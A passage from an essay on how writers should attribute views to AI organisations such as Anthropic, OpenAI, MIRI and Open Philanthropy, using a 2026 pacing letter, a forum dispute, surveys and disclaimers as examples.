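Both companies then endorsed the letter. Anthropic said that it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. These statements made the request an organisational position at both companies. Senior people at Google and Meta had also signed, including Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist, but their signatures alone don't commit their employers.

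The signatures on the letter are good evidence that people were willing to make the request, but poor evidence that they would have made it against their employer's wishes. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. An employee takes very little risk by signing a letter that their employer helped to write and then endorsed.

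The signers also had different reasons for signing. The Decoder reported from the comments on the letter's website that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government intervened. Leo Gao of OpenAI, however, wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to slow down to survive.

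Gilbert's account fits the letter well. The signers committed only to one request, so a reader can't assume that Sawyer shares Gao's fears or that Gao has Sawyer's doubts. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer either to models that break into other companies' computers or to the end of humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and wise, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. That is probably true, but the ambiguity also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer thinks.

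### Who "Open Phil" and "Anthropic" are

In a forum dispute in 2026, people on both sides made serious mistakes about what an organisation believed. A longtime MIRI employee posted a summary of views that he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning those in and around the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to the summary, they thought that good scientists should worry only about risks visible today, and that people who feared AI should play down their concerns to build political influence.

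A researcher who regularly talked to the funder's former AI staff called this extremely confused. He thought parts of it described Anthropic's leaders reasonably well. But the people who had done most of the funder's AI risk work had been thinking in detail about future dangers for years, and he had never felt any pressure from them to play anything down. He named five of them, none of whom still worked there.

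The head of another organisation in the field replied that the researcher had picked the wrong people. He took the summary to be about the leadership, including the grantmaker's current chief executive, and thought it was roughly accurate about them, though somewhat unfair. He had come to think that staff one level down held more reasonable beliefs, but that this had surprisingly little effect on what the organisation did. Another reader pointed out that an organisation can change a great deal when its senior people leave, so it would be strange to attribute the same views to it before and after.

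These people disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggested. One meant the former AI team, another meant the present leadership, and the original summary had combined both with a general complaint about the culture around them. The summary's author apologised for the wording, which he called needlessly confusing and sloppy. He also said he had deliberately built his criticisms into the summary, so he never expected the people he was describing to accept it.

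A blogger who defended Anthropic in the same dispute had to make a similar retraction. He had accused MIRI of undermining other safety advocates as a strategy, because several of its communications staff seemed to be doing so. When others told him that the staff were expressing personal opinions, he said he had assumed that if enough of them said something in a serious voice, it was in some sense an official statement.

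Two of the participants also asked an AI model to search the writings of a former researcher at the funder, to find out whether she had ever held the views in the summary. The first gave the model the original wording and thought it found nothing of the kind. The second asked the model to rephrase the views so that somebody might endorse them, and it then gave a "strong yes" to the claim that advocates should be selective in how they present their concerns. Almost anybody who has written a press release would agree with that claim, so the second search didn't support the original accusation. A critic who softens a claim to find evidence for it should make only the softened claim.

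### Devices that make attribution easier

Organisations can prevent many of these misunderstandings with little effort. On the page explaining its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy stated that "we" mainly referred to the opinions of Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Karnofsky, so readers could tell whose doubts about MIRI they were reading. It added that the people who investigated the grant had reviewed the page but had not written it. It also reported disagreement, noting that some advisors thought versions of MIRI's research direction could be very valuable if pursued effectively.

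MIRI has explained what its bylines mean. In a footnote to the 2018 update that announced its nondisclosure policy, Nate Soares wrote that several staff members had written the post together. His name on it meant that he endorsed it, that many of the ideas came largely from him and that he had written "a decent number of the words". Bylines had meant roughly this on MIRI's blog for some time. The post says that "none of us" expected the new research to die soon, and that "some of us" hoped it would open a way to attack all the basic problems. A critic who wrote that MIRI had expected to solve the whole problem would be ignoring this distinction.

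Signed dissents provide more information. Judges on many appeal courts publish theirs, and members of America's National Transportation Safety Board can attach separate statements to its accident reports. In the example of the three directors, Ben could write that he accepted the danger but doubted that anyone could enforce a halt. Readers would understand both the official position and why a majority of the board opposed it. The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" served much the same purpose, but only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left one. But an organisation's opponents will quote its dissents, and the dissenter has to go on working with the majority.

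Surveys can show how opinion is spread if they report their numbers properly. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. He found the field more divided than an outsider might infer. Seven of the 17 accepted to some degree the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. McLean warns that the other eight didn't necessarily disagree, because he didn't raise every topic in every interview. The share who accept the story could therefore be anywhere between 41% and 88%. The results also leave out an important group, because nobody from MIRI, which several respondents criticised, was available for an interview.

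It also helps to show people what one plans to say about them. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed early signers of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Every interviewee read and approved the account of their views. This protects against misunderstanding, but people may also remove true statements they regret. A journalist could instead keep the original quotations and let interviewees correct errors.

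### How to word an attribution

A writer should attribute a view to the smallest group that the evidence supports. The table gives wordings for some common kinds of evidence about an organisation called X.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One employee's post | "A researcher at X wrote that ..." |
| A letter that some employees signed | "About 3% of X's employees signed a letter asking for ..." |
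| An interview with the chief executive | "X's chief executive said ..." |
| A statement in the organisation's name | "X said ..." |
| A policy in force | "X's policy of 24 February states ..." |
| Spending, staffing or a decision | "X spent ..." or "X released ..." |

The lower rows aren't always better evidence of what people think. A policy shows what an organisation has committed to, while an unguarded post may reveal more about what its researchers fear. The wording should show readers which kind of evidence they are getting.

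The table omits "X believes" because the phrase doesn't show which document or people it refers to. A writer who wants to use it should be able to name them. "X's leaders believe" is only a little better unless the writer says which leaders, as the dispute over Open Philanthropy showed.

Estimates of risk need particular care. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The researcher who defended Open Philanthropy's former staff thought that Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%. These figures may all be accurate, because they answer different questions and the third is another person's guess at Amodei's view. But a reader who saw each reported as "Anthropic's estimate" would conclude that the company was confused or dishonest.

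An organisation's views can also change over time, so an attribution should include a date. A sentence that begins "Open Philanthropy thought" should give the year, because the organisation's staff and name have both changed. Views attributed to any company that rewrites its safety framework every few months should be dated too.

A writer also shouldn't treat silence as a view. As the software developer Simon Willison noted, Anthropic did not sign a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some readers might have concluded that it wanted to ban them. Three days later Anthropic published its own position, in which it warned about the misuse of such models but said it had never advocated a ban. Until then, a writer could accurately say only that Anthropic had not signed.

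Critics sometimes need to describe a view more bluntly than the people who hold it would. They can do this honestly by first giving a version that those people would accept and then arguing that it amounts to something worse. The MIRI employee's summary would have caused much less trouble if he had separated his description of the view from his criticism of it.

### Whether disclaimers let organisations off too easily

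Careful attribution could help organisations avoid responsibility. A company might let its safety researchers talk about extinction, which reassures worried recruits, while its lobbyists tell legislators that strict rules are unnecessary. The company could benefit from both messages and, if anyone complained about either, avoid defending it by saying that the speaker had expressed a personal view.

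This worry is reasonable. The investors who thought Amodei had promised not to push the frontier of AI capability had no official company position to hold Anthropic to, even though the company had benefited from their belief.

But if journalists ignored disclaimers and reported every employee's remark as the company's view, companies would have a strong reason to vet or forbid such remarks, and outsiders would lose some of the few candid opinions they get. Hubinger probably couldn't have published his estimate if everyone had treated it as a statement by Anthropic. Disclaimers can also describe a document accurately. Struckman and Kupiec warn that their paper doesn't necessarily reflect even their own views, which makes sense because they were reporting what other people had told them.

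Readers can distinguish useful disclaimers from evasive ones by when the speaker or the organisation made them. "I'm speaking for myself" at the top of a post lets readers discount it from the start. A disclaimer that appears only after a remark causes trouble deserves much less credit, especially if the organisation had already approved the remark. The complaint about GiveWell's interview fails because the Institute's president had arranged the conversation and corrected the notes.

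The speaker's rank also affects whether a view can be attributed to the organisation. A junior engineer can say that a personal opinion has no connection to the company's plans, but a chief executive who tells an investor what the company will release next is describing those plans, even if he says he is speaking personally. Epoch's director could fairly say that his hopes for AI were his own, but not his views on which projects Epoch takes on, because he helps to choose them.

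An organisation should disown flattering remarks as readily as embarrassing ones. Suppose ten employees make alarming comments and ten make reassuring ones, all in a personal capacity. If the organisation tells reporters that eight of the alarming comments don't represent its views, but quotes all ten reassuring ones in its advertising, it has adopted the reassuring comments as its own, and readers can infer its position from them.

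An organisation that disowns a view should state its own view or say that it has none. Epoch does this when it says that its staff are split and that the organisation takes no side. If a company replies only that an employee "does not speak for us", a journalist should report that it declined to give a position. Companies could make this easier by publishing a short list of who may speak for them and on which subjects.
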